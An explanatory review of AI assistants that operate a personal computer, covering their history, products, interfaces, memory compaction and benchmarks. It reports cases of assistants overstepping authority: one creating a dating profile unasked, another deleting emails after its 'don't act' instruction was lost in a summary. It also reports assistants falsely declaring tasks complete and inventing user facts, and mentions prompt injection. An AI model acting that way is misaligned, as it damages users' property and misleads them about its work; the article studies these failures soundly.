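# Language-model assistants that act on a personal computer: making them useful and predictable

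## What these assistants are and what users want from them

A language-model assistant that acts on a personal computer is software that carries out tasks on the user's machine in response to ordinary written or spoken requests. It can read the screen and files, click, type, run commands and send messages. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers in text, it works directly in the user's mail, documents and accounts, so a mistake can change or destroy something the user owns.

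The *assistant* is the whole system that receives and acts on a request such as "find the unpaid invoices in my mail and put them in a spreadsheet". It includes a *model*, a neural network that reads text and images and produces the next action or reply. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the assistant also includes a *harness*, the software around the model that offers it tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. A *tool call* is one structured request by the model for an action, such as opening a file or running a command.

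The harness first sends the model the user's sentence and a list of available tools, perhaps one that searches mail, one that opens a message and one that writes a file. The model responds with a tool call, say a search for the word "invoice" over the past year. The harness runs the search and adds the forty messages it finds to the text the model reads next. The model then requests the first message, then its attachment, and this continues until the model replies to the user instead of making another tool call. When the AI company Anthropic released a test version of such a system to developers in October 2024, it supplied only the model, as Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Developers had to provide their own computer and send the model text and screenshots of the computer's current state.

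Unlike older automation, these assistants work without anyone writing down the order of the steps beforehand. In *Agents on the Desktop*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) writes that until recently most practical systems outside programming followed workflows that a developer specified, because those were more reliable. He describes the newer design, in which the model picks each step, as an "important, if still not entirely reliable, alternative". A script that collects every message with "Invoice" in the subject line will do so consistently, but it will always miss a bill that a plumber typed into the body of an email. A model may well catch that bill, but it may also count a payment reminder as a second invoice.

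### Delegation against direct control

People tend to give these assistants dull chores with many small steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced an assistant that works in a web browser, lists filling out forms, ordering groceries and booking a campsite. Ng's examples are editing local files, reading and sending messages, and preparing a daily news summary. Freelancers and small businesses have used OpenClaw, a free assistant from late 2025, to research prospective customers and to connect with their customer databases. Companies chose some of these examples to sell a product, so the examples are only weak evidence of what people would ask for if they trusted the software completely. Ng, for one, does not trust commercial desktop assistants with highly confidential work, because he dislikes some of their data-retention policies and because a small mistake could make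 a document lose its legal privilege.

Users want an assistant to do chores for them, and they want to stay in control of their computer while it does. At two conferences, Shneiderman and Maes debated how far those wishes conflict (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces with quick, reversible actions, selection by pointing and immediate visible results. He wanted users to understand the display, feel in control and find the system predictable, because he thought they would not otherwise take responsibility for what they did with it.

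Shneiderman supported this with a plot of 4,700 juvenile-justice cases. His team first took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but the dots represented young people whom the police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person notices at a glance. He also pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help them.

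Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, thought delegating to software agents was unavoidable because the Web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and the number of tasks kept growing. She also thought people didn't want to do some jobs themselves. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for engine repair. One of her laboratory's agents, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to offer a CD for $12, hold that price until the two months allowed for the sale were nearly over, and accept no less than $9. Maes was content to give up control of details to save time, as long as users "never feel out of control".

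Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts beneath the interface, as long as the interface stays predictable, much as a disk system rearranges its storage while a user's file stays where the user saved it. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to bypass them. She thought they still disagreed because he designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for casual users of a disorderly Web.

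Maes also restricted her claim. She expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing, so she worked on applications where an error, such as suggesting an irrelevant web page, does little harm. An assistant that can send mail and delete folders falls outside that restriction.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Shneiderman used "predictable" to mean that users can foresee what their actions will produce. For current assistants, the word also covers consistency across repeated runs and awareness of likely failure. An assistant can have any one of these three properties without the others.

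Consistency means that the same request gives the same result. If the user asks for the unpaid invoices twice, with no new mail in between, the two spreadsheets should match. Researchers can test this by running one task many times and measuring *outcome consistency*, the degree to which the runs all succeed or all fail. The measure ignores the steps the assistant takes, so one that opens the messages in a different order each time can still get a perfect score. An assistant that fails every time can also get a perfect score, so the measure means little without a success rate.

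Foresight means being able to predict what the assistant will and will not do. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet of invoices expects the assistant to read their email and write one file. Most people would not expect it to email a supplier about a missing invoice, even though that would serve the request. Doing so would be *overreach*, which is an action meant to serve the user's goal that goes beyond what the user authorised.

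Jack Luo, a computer science student, described a similar case in February 2026. He had set up his OpenClaw assistant to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for AI agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches, which he had never explicitly told it to do. An instruction to explore authorises some actions without specifying which, so it can be hard to tell whether an assistant has gone beyond it.

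No single score measures how well users can foresee what an assistant will do. The evidence comes from tests that count unauthorised actions and from *prompt injection* attacks, in which someone places text in a page, file or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Studies of permission prompts, the dialogues that ask a user to allow or refuse one action, are also relevant because users who approve without reading may not know what they are allowing.

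An assistant shows awareness of likely failure by reporting which parts of its work may be wrong. If one invoice is a bad scan with an illegible total, an assistant that marks that row as doubtful spares the user from checking all the others. *Calibration* measures how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the rows it marks as 90 per cent certain, about nine in ten should be correct. With good calibration, even a fairly unreliable assistant can be worth using, because the user knows which rows to check. Poor calibration does most harm in an assistant that is usually right, because the user has stopped checking and the few wrong rows look just like the rest.

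### The same access helps and harms

An assistant needs permission to move and delete messages to tidy a mailbox, and with that permission it can also empty the mailbox. The mail software receives the same kind of delete command in both cases, and the command doesn't record whether the user would have wanted to keep the message. Permission to read messages raises the same problem, because a search broad enough to find every invoice also reaches password-reset links and letters from the doctor.

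Narrower access solves part of this. The invoice task doesn't require deleting or sending mail, so a harness could withhold both permissions without affecting the task. The tidying task needs almost all of the permissions that make it dangerous, so the designer has to make the action itself less harmful, for example by moving messages to a recoverable folder. Programs on a personal computer often start with far more access than either task needs because they run under the user's account. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

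Commercial products tend towards wide access. Apple's Mac App Store requires programs to run in a *sandbox*, which restricts them to chosen files, programs and network addresses. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), says the ChatGPT and Claude apps for the Mac are not in that store because they do too many things outside the sandbox.

Meta staff tested the company's assistant, Muse, for months before its release. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) recalls that they had never let a program work unsupervised with their email, calendars and a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and that the results were not always what they had intended. Meta then designed the system on the assumption that the data the assistant reads might contain attacks on it. Sheasha still expects mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones. This developer's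 forecast was made on launch day and needs checking against what happened afterwards.

### From the Office Assistant to the Mac assistants

The Office Assistant, an animated character in Microsoft Office 97, was the first proactive helper that a very large number of people used. Its best-known version was a paperclip named Clippit, soon nicknamed Clippy. When a user typed an address followed by "Dear", the paperclip appeared and offered to help write a letter. Part of the technology came from Microsoft Bob, an earlier product that Shneiderman had cited in the 1997 debate as a failed attempt at a social interface. Users found the paperclip intrusive and its advice ill-suited to what they were doing. Its errors did about as little harm as Maes could have wanted, but people still resented it because each error interrupted them. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and removed it from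 Office 2007.

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (22 October 2024) describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, to offer computer use in a public beta. Anthropic had taught the model to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type, so that it could use programs designed for people instead of needing a separate tool for each task. On OSWorld, a set of test tasks on a computer, the model completed 14.9 per cent using screenshots alone, against 7.8 per cent for the next-best system, and 22.0 per cent when allowed more steps. It still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, roughly the restriction Maes had placed on her own agents.

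OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. Operator worked in its own remote browser rather than on the user's computer, so it could not access local files. OpenAI designed it to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. It had difficulty with complicated interfaces such as calendars and slideshow editors. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI integrated it into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

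OpenClaw took the opposite approach to access. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine and connects to an outside company's model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user talks to it through a messaging service such as Signal or Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By 2 March 2026, about 247,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

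Its broad access worried some of its own developers, and one maintainer warned that anyone who did not understand how to run a command line could not use it safely. In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier but left the sandbox off by default, so the people least able to judge the risk could now install it but would have to find the sandbox setting and turn it on themselves.

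Large companies brought similar assistants to the Mac in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. At launch it ran on a cloud computer dedicated to each user, with connections to email and other services. A Mac app followed nine days later (Hall, 2026, *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac*). According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Tsai, the app lets Muse work with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail inside the Mac's own applications. Tsai also quotes a journalist who complained that Muse knew the contents of messages he had never given it access to. The commentator M.G. Siegler found that readers most often responded to his writing on Muse by saying they would never trust Meta with their data. Even so, the iPhone version ranked first in the American App Store on 22 September.

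Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac on 19 November. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as a way to automate repetitive tasks across apps and websites, and *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app* (Moon, 2026) mentions filling out forms and listing items on eBay. Kasbah also sold second-hand goods, but it traded in a marketplace built for agents, under a price floor its user had set, whereas Gemini works through apps and websites designed for people.

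## How an assistant reads a screen and acts on it

The model and harness work in a loop, with the model reading the result of each action before it picks the next one. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example from Microsoft that works only in a web browser. At each turn the model receives a screenshot and the page's address, writes a short note on what it sees and intends, and outputs one of seventeen actions. Most are things a person does with a mouse or keyboard. The others include storing a fact for later, asking the user a question and ending the task.

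Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, treat this as control under partial observation. The assistant has a goal *g* and a set of constraints *c*. At step *t* it receives an observation *oₜ*, holds some record *hₜ* of the earlier steps, and chooses an action *aₜ*:

*aₜ* ~ π( · | *hₜ*, *oₜ*, *g*, *c* )

The policy π gives every possible action a probability, and ~ means the model draws one action from that distribution, which is one reason two runs of the same request can differ. The constraints appear beside the goal in the formula, but in a basic assistant they are only more text for the model to read, and the loop itself doesn't block actions that break them.

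The observation shows only part of the computer's state. Sager, Meyer and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that a screenshot may show only the program in front, while the state includes everything that is running. An observation can also go out of date. Most of the systems in their survey take a screenshot only after their own actions, so they can miss changes that happen in between. If a new email arrives and pushes the inbox down by one row, a click meant for the third message opens the second. Some harnesses take screenshots even less often. The one Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* can run sixteen inputs before it takes the next screenshot, which saves time but lets a mistake in the first input go unseen until the other fifteen have run.

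### Four ways of acting

An assistant can look at screenshots and click at coordinates. It can read the *accessibility tree*, the list of on-screen controls that an operating system keeps for screen readers. It can call an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that one program offers to others. It can also write shell commands or code. Many products combine several of these methods.

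| Way of acting | What the model receives | What it can reach | How it fails | How easily a person can read the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and clicks | A picture of the screen | Almost any program with a window | The click misses, or the screen has changed | Poorly: "click at 640, 212" means nothing without the picture |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of controls with their names and types | Programs that label their controls properly | Controls are missing or have no name | Well: "press the button Send" |
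| API | Descriptions of functions, then the data they return | Only the operations that a developer has exposed | The needed operation is missing or works differently from its description | Well: "send email", with the recipient and text |
| Shell or code | Text output and error messages | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox prevents it | One wrong line can affect many files | Completely, but only for someone who knows the language |

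An assistant can use a wide range of software through screenshots because nearly every program draws a window for people. Early models could not place a click precisely, so developers drew numbered boxes over the controls or added a second model to turn a description such as "the red button" into coordinates. Current models write the coordinates as ordinary text, according to Aggarwal and Welleck. The effect of a click still depends on things not shown in the screenshot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists keyboard focus, timing, window layout and passing notifications among them.

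With the accessibility tree, an assistant doesn't need coordinates, but the tree's quality depends on each program's developer. Sager and colleagues consider it more dependable on Android than on Windows, where it is often incomplete and programs use many different toolkits, some of them very old. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a test of desktop assistants for blind users, therefore supplied a screenshot as well as the Windows tree. It isn't clear that this combination generally helps, because the extra text can also distract the model.

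With an API, one call such as "create event" replaces a series of clicks, but somebody has to write that function first. A shell command can sort a whole folder in one line. Chen and colleagues note that commands and API calls are usually easier to log than clicks, but each one also carries more authority, so a mistake can do more harm. However, a single click on "Delete all" can be just as serious.

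Tests comparing these interfaces differ on which performs better, and much of the difference seems to come from which operations each interface offered. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of assistant the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications and used the same automatic check of the final state for both. One kind used screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The other used ready-made commands for each application and was not allowed to edit files directly, so its interface was closer to an API than to an unrestricted shell. The best screen-based assistant passed 59.1 per cent of the tasks and the best command-based one 48.2 per cent.

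The researchers then read 80 failed runs of each kind. In 93.8 per cent of the command-based failures, the main cause was a command that was missing or did not match its description. Repairing the commands raised success to 69.3 per cent, but the researchers used the checker's requirements to decide what to repair, so this figure is an upper limit and not a fair score. In 61.3 per cent of the screen-based failures, the assistant did steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped early. In the rest, it did not find the right control.

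Aggarwal and Welleck gave both interfaces the same operations from the start. The interfaces scored within four points of each other, and each did better on two of the four tasks. The tasks involved moving through simulated buildings and marking objects in scans and videos, so the result may not apply to office work.

Commands are faster than working through the screen. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line assistant took 141 seconds on average, while two screen-based ones took 288 and 622 seconds but succeeded more often. Commands also suit requests that cover many items at once. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested assistants on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. Command-line assistants led by about 52 points at totalling and ranking and by 41 at filtering on several conditions, and no screen-based assistant scored above 11 per cent on tasks that crossed several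 apps. The choice of tasks inflates the lead, but the invoice request is this sort of task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using structured calls wherever suitable ones exist and the screen for everything else, which also gives the user more actions that a person can read.

### Memory within a task

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the record of the task each time. The record grows until it no longer fits the model's input limit, which is measured in tokens (short pieces of text). Screenshots use up the space quickly. Fara-1.5's record includes all its earlier notes and actions but only the three latest screenshots. If the model reads an invoice total off the screen and doesn't write it down, the total is lost a few steps later, so one of its seventeen actions is for storing facts.

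On longer tasks, many harnesses have a model summarise the record and then continue from the summary, which researchers call *compaction*. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model for a "handoff summary for another agent" with the progress so far, important constraints and the next steps. It then keeps the original request, the summary and the most recent action with its result, and drops the rest. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the coding assistant Claude Code reloads its main instruction file and up to five recently used files from disk after compaction. It reloads rules that apply only to certain folders when the model next uses a matching file.

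Once the harness deletes a message the user typed mid-conversation, the assistant can't reread it as it could a file. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replacing earlier conversation with summaries on long programming and research tasks. For two models with input limits of about a million tokens, scores hardly changed when the harness summarised earlier and more often. However, in one set of tasks that came with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

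In 44 real coding sessions, the same researchers found that summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9 per cent of their instructions on how to work and 36.8 per cent of their instructions on what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary favours information needed to continue the task, and that instructions on what to leave alone aren't needed for that.

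Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a personal task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an assistant running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the missing text was not the only cause.

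Across the wider tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions, compared with 81 per cent of all user constraints in the real coding sessions. Leading products probably keep more than 17 per cent, because most of the summarising models tested were fairly small and many of the conversations were made by joining unrelated ones. Keeping the user's constraints in a list separate from the summary raised the figure above 90 per cent.

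Summaries can also add things. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied OpenClaw's summarising prompt on tasks in simulated applications. They estimate that up to 67.7 per cent of the "open to-dos" in the summaries had no basis in anything the applications had returned. One user asked the assistant to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the assistant sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. Of 35 failed runs the researchers traced, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific line of a summary.

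In a further test with one model, the success rate fell from 84.1 per cent with the full record to 76.8 per cent with summaries. Summarising reduced consistency more, with the share of tasks solved in all three runs falling from 78.6 to 64.3 per cent. Deleting the unsupported lines raised that share by between 2.1 and 8.9 points, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

### The invoice request, step by step

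Suppose the user asks for the unpaid invoices in a spreadsheet, and the assistant can use both the screen and a shell.

1. **The harness sends the request and the list of tools.** The model has to decide what "unpaid" means and may settle on "no receipt in the mailbox". No later observation tests that reading.
2. **The model searches for "invoice" and gets forty messages.** The plumber's bill doesn't contain the word, so it is missing. Forty results look complete, and nothing reveals the gap.
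3. **It opens the first message.** If new mail has shifted the list, the click opens the wrong one. The next screenshot shows an unexpected sender, and the model can go back.
4. **It reads the attachment.** A blurred scan turns 1,250 euros into 7,250. The model will see the conflict only if the email repeats the amount.
5. **It looks for a payment.** It finds a confirmation from the same supplier for last month's bill and marks this one as paid. The search worked, so the mistake looks like progress.
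6. **The harness summarises the record after twenty-five messages.** The user had added "leave out anything from my landlord" along the way, and the summary omits it. The model has no other record to compare it with.
7. **The model saves the file under a name the user already uses.** In the spreadsheet program, a dialogue would normally ask whether to replace the old file. A shell command may overwrite it and print nothing.
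8. **The model reports that it has finished, after reading thirty-eight of the forty messages.** The loop has ended, so there is no next observation.

The loop is good at exposing misplaced clicks but much worse with misjudgements of a screen that looks normal, which account for most of the errors above.

### Clearer interfaces and better instructions

One remedy is to change the program and leave the assistant alone. In May 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tested this with pairs of interfaces that had the same functions, such as two versions of a word processor. The baseline version followed ten well-known usability rules for human users. The revised version added one or more of four rules for assistants:

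- keep important states visible in a still picture;
- keep layouts and controls consistent;
- provide an explicit control for going forward, going back and recovering;
- offer help as ready-made procedures instead of long text.

In one revision, for example, buttons for rotating and moving an image replaced dragging it with the mouse.

Three assistants attempted the tasks, with at most 30 steps each. Each rule alone raised the success rate by 10 to 35 points. With all four rules together, success rose from 13 to 59 per cent for the first assistant, from 12 to 54 for the second and from 21 to 61 for the third. Average time fell by a third to a half. Human judges who compared screenshots of the two versions mostly rated them equal.

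The gains are large partly because the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts they had changed and used small models, which have more room to improve. The judges looked at pictures and recorded steps rather than working with the programs for a day. Even so, the same models made far fewer errors when the screen showed them more. Visible states and explicit controls are also close to what Shneiderman wanted for people in 1997.

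An assistant can also use a *world model*, which predicts what the screen will show after an action, to compare several actions before taking one. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether such predictions still help an assistant that already has a tutorial for the task. They paired 360 everyday desktop tasks and 169 tasks in scientific software with tutorials. People had checked 110 of the tutorials, and a model with web search had written the rest. At each step, a single model proposed three actions and then, acting as a judge, chose one.

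The researchers compared judging proposed actions with no prediction of the result, with a prediction in words, and with a perfect prediction. To get the perfect predictions, they saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out each proposed action, took a screenshot of the result and then restored the saved state. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized model, with up to 50 steps per everyday task.

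| What the judge could see | Success without a tutorial | Success with a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predictions in words | 47.0–49.4% | 51.5–54.0% |
| Real future screenshots | 46.8–50.6% | 57.5–58.0% |

The tutorial raised success by ten points. Adding real future screenshots, which served as perfect predictions, raised it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant. In the scientific software, which the model knew less well, the tutorial raised success from 18.3 to 40.2 per cent, and adding perfect predictions again made no significant difference.

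To find out why runs failed even with perfect predictions, Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort 2,116 of these failures. The most common failure was misjudging whether the task was complete. The judge would see an unfinished result and still choose the action that ended the task. The researchers used models from a single family and gave the judge no special training, so a stronger or better-trained judge might make better use of the same predictions. In this experiment, the assistants lacked knowledge of procedure and good judgement, which better predictions did not supply. The tutorials were easy to get, since the ones a model wrote worked as well as the ones people had checked on the 110 tasks that had both.

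### Free choice and fixed workflows

A tutorial suggests an order of steps, but the model can ignore it. A *fixed workflow* enforces the order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a workflow in which the developer programs the sequence, branches and retry rules, and the model decides only what happens inside each step. For invoices, ordinary code could fetch every message from the past year and give the model one at a time with the question "Is this a bill, and if so, for how much and due when?" The code would then write the rows. The model could not email a supplier, because no step sends mail, and it could not stop after thirty-eight messages, because the code controls how many it is given.

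*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated 19 tasks, including email searches and calendar entries, and found that assistants tend to use the same tools in the same order but fill in different details. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the average similarity between runs at about 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details, such as the search term or the date range. Fixing the order therefore removes the smaller part of the variation. A developer who wants the same spreadsheet each time also has to fix the search terms, the date range and the meaning of terms such as "unpaid", and the model could still misread a total.

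*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using a fixed workflow when a task's stages stay the same: less variation, easier debugging and tighter control of costs. There is little direct evidence on whether such workflows lower the success rate. In one early comparison on fixing software bugs, a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and checking did better than letting the model plan. A test on one scientific workflow found no loss of accuracy, but it included only about five to ten runs. Some designs also keep the plan fixed for security, so that text in an email cannot change it.

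A workflow can handle only a limited range of requests. Someone who wants the same invoice list every Monday can reasonably have a developer, or a coding assistant, write the steps once. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* includes deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The steps for that request can't be written in advance because they depend on what the assistant finds in the calendar. It may need to read a contract one day and find a train the next.

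## How useful assistants are on personal tasks

Researchers mostly measure usefulness by giving an assistant predefined tasks on a virtual computer. Each task has a starting state, an instruction, a limit on time or steps, and a check of the final state. In OSWorld, which Anthropic used to test its first computer-use model in 2024, the assistant starts on a saved Linux desktop, reads an instruction in plain English and works until it declares the task finished or reaches the limit. A script then checks whether the final state of the machine meets the task's requirements.

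The score depends on the step limit and the script that checks the result, as well as on the model. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the results that OSWorld's maintainers have verified, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9 per cent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100. The script can also be too lenient. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the script checks only the stops, a driving route passes. An assistant that finishes the task but also deletes an unrelated file will pass unless the script checks that the file still exists.

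In March 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 per cent on OSWorld, slightly above the human score. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) gives that score as 72.4 per cent. By 7 August Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5 83.4 per cent. The top score was 90.2 per cent, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a harness that also lets the model act by writing code. Most entries come from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

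Some harnesses improve their score by trying each task several times and choosing the best attempt. Simular's Agent S3, running on GPT-5, went from 62.6 to 69.9 per cent with ten attempts per task. This works on a virtual computer that resets between attempts, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Longer tasks

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two programs. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the assistant has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through mail and bank records. It also has to react to an email that arrives while it works and ask a simulated user to clear up an inconsistency.

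The check covers an average of 27 points per task and yields two scores. The partial score gives credit for each correct point, while the strict score counts only tasks with every point correct. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and a strict score of 20.6 per cent. The assistants could click and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during a task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks of their own work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing errors.

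Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev, which collects results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 per cent partial and 41.7 per cent strict, although Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. Simular's Sai scored 73.0 per cent partial and 28.25 per cent strict. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent partial on a subset of the tasks. The strict score better reflects how useful an assistant is, because an employer may well reject an expense claim that is only three-quarters right.

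### One person's accounts and history

Most tests of this kind specify which program to use and include little personal data. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills a Linux desktop with the records of one person, Michael Scott, the paper-company manager from the American television comedy *The Office*. He is already logged in to 17 simulated web applications modelled on services such as Gmail, WhatsApp, Uber and Chase Bank. They hold 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and 402 food orders, among other records. The records fit together, so his trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, emails and chat messages.

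The researchers read 2,749 requests from OpenClaw's online community and adapted some of them into 184 tasks of six types.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded action | 64 | Send Pam $100 after checking that she is a contact |
| Multi-step orchestration | 48 | Revive a fan club: find recruits, draft an invitation and schedule a party |
| Cross-source reconciliation | 25 | Work out whether the card balance covers two booked trips |
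| Aggregation and reporting | 23 | Rank the people he sends money to, in a spreadsheet |
| Personal lookup | 13 | Find his airline loyalty tier and miles |
| Pattern inference | 11 | Work out what he usually tips on food deliveries |

Each task has three to thirteen criteria. A second model judges each criterion from the full record of actions and screenshots, and a task counts as perfect only if the assistant meets all of them. The table below gives the share of perfect tasks in the June paper and in Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), dated 15 July.

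| Model | Perfect, June | Perfect, July | Average share of criteria met, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 62.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen-CUA | – | 58.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 58.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 55.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 55.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 | – | 51.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 45.1% | 83.6% |
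| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 6.5% | 24.1% |

Several models scored much higher in July than in June. The two Claude models in both columns took the same average number of steps each time, so a change in grading probably explains their higher scores. Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen-CUA and Qwen 3.7 were also allowed up to 200 steps, while the others were allowed 100. These differences make the order of neighbouring models uncertain, but not the gap between the two score columns. Even the best model, which met nearly 90 per cent of the criteria, left something wrong or undone in 38 per cent of tasks.

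Jang and colleagues sorted the June failures by cause, counting each missed criterion separately. The most common cause was declaring the task finished too early, with 354 cases, 235 of them from GPT models. Often the assistant worked out an answer in the shell but never did the requested work in the application. In another 323 cases it skipped an application it needed. It gave up after an on-screen error in 129 cases, left a document incomplete in 47 and invented facts about Michael in 31. The first two causes make up about three-quarters of the total, and both can leave a user thinking the job is done. Nguyen and colleagues also found that misjudging completion was the most common failure.

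Personal context makes tasks harder mainly because users leave out what they already know. To order "the usual", an assistant has to look through the order history, and to tell whether Michael can afford two holidays, it has to find his bookings in one place and his balance in another. It also has to work out which applications are relevant before it can use them. Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 66 per cent of the tasks that involved a single application but 36 per cent of those that involved seven or more, where GPT-5.5 managed 4.5 per cent. Tasks with more applications also take more steps, so the lower scores may partly reflect the length of the tasks rather than the difficulty of finding personal facts.

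Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed nine of the eleven tasks about unstated habits (82 per cent) but only seven of the thirteen simple lookups (54 per cent). There are too few tasks to say which type is harder, though one would expect the lookups to be easier.

Using a single, fictional user also limits the test. A model that knows the series can guess who Pam is, which it couldn't do for a stranger. The records came from one specification, so they contradict each other less than a real person's mail and calendar would. Both differences probably make the tasks easier than they would be on a real person's computer.

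### What people preferred when they watched

In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people set their own tasks and judged the results. Each participant chose a Windows or Linux cloud desktop, optionally added files or websites, and typed a request. Two unnamed assistants then carried it out on identical machines. The participant watched recordings of both, marked each as correct or not, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The published ranking uses 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of whom were paid.

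The researchers turned the votes into a ranking by giving each assistant a strength β. The probability that people prefer assistant A to assistant B is then

*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^β(A) / (*e*^β(A) + *e*^β(B))

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest strength, 1167 on the Elo scale used in chess, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was second with 1140. That gap means people would choose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 54 per cent of the time. Participants judged Claude Sonnet 4 correct in 52.0 per cent of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 52.3 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all twelve assistants, so only the findings about what people valued still matter.

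Correctness mattered most to participants. When two assistants made about equal progress, people preferred the one that interacted well with the user and noticed and corrected its own mistakes. They also valued sensible planning and useful partial progress. OpenAI's Operator ranked just above CoAct-1, an assistant that can also write code, although participants judged Operator correct less often (37.4 against 41.8 per cent). CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

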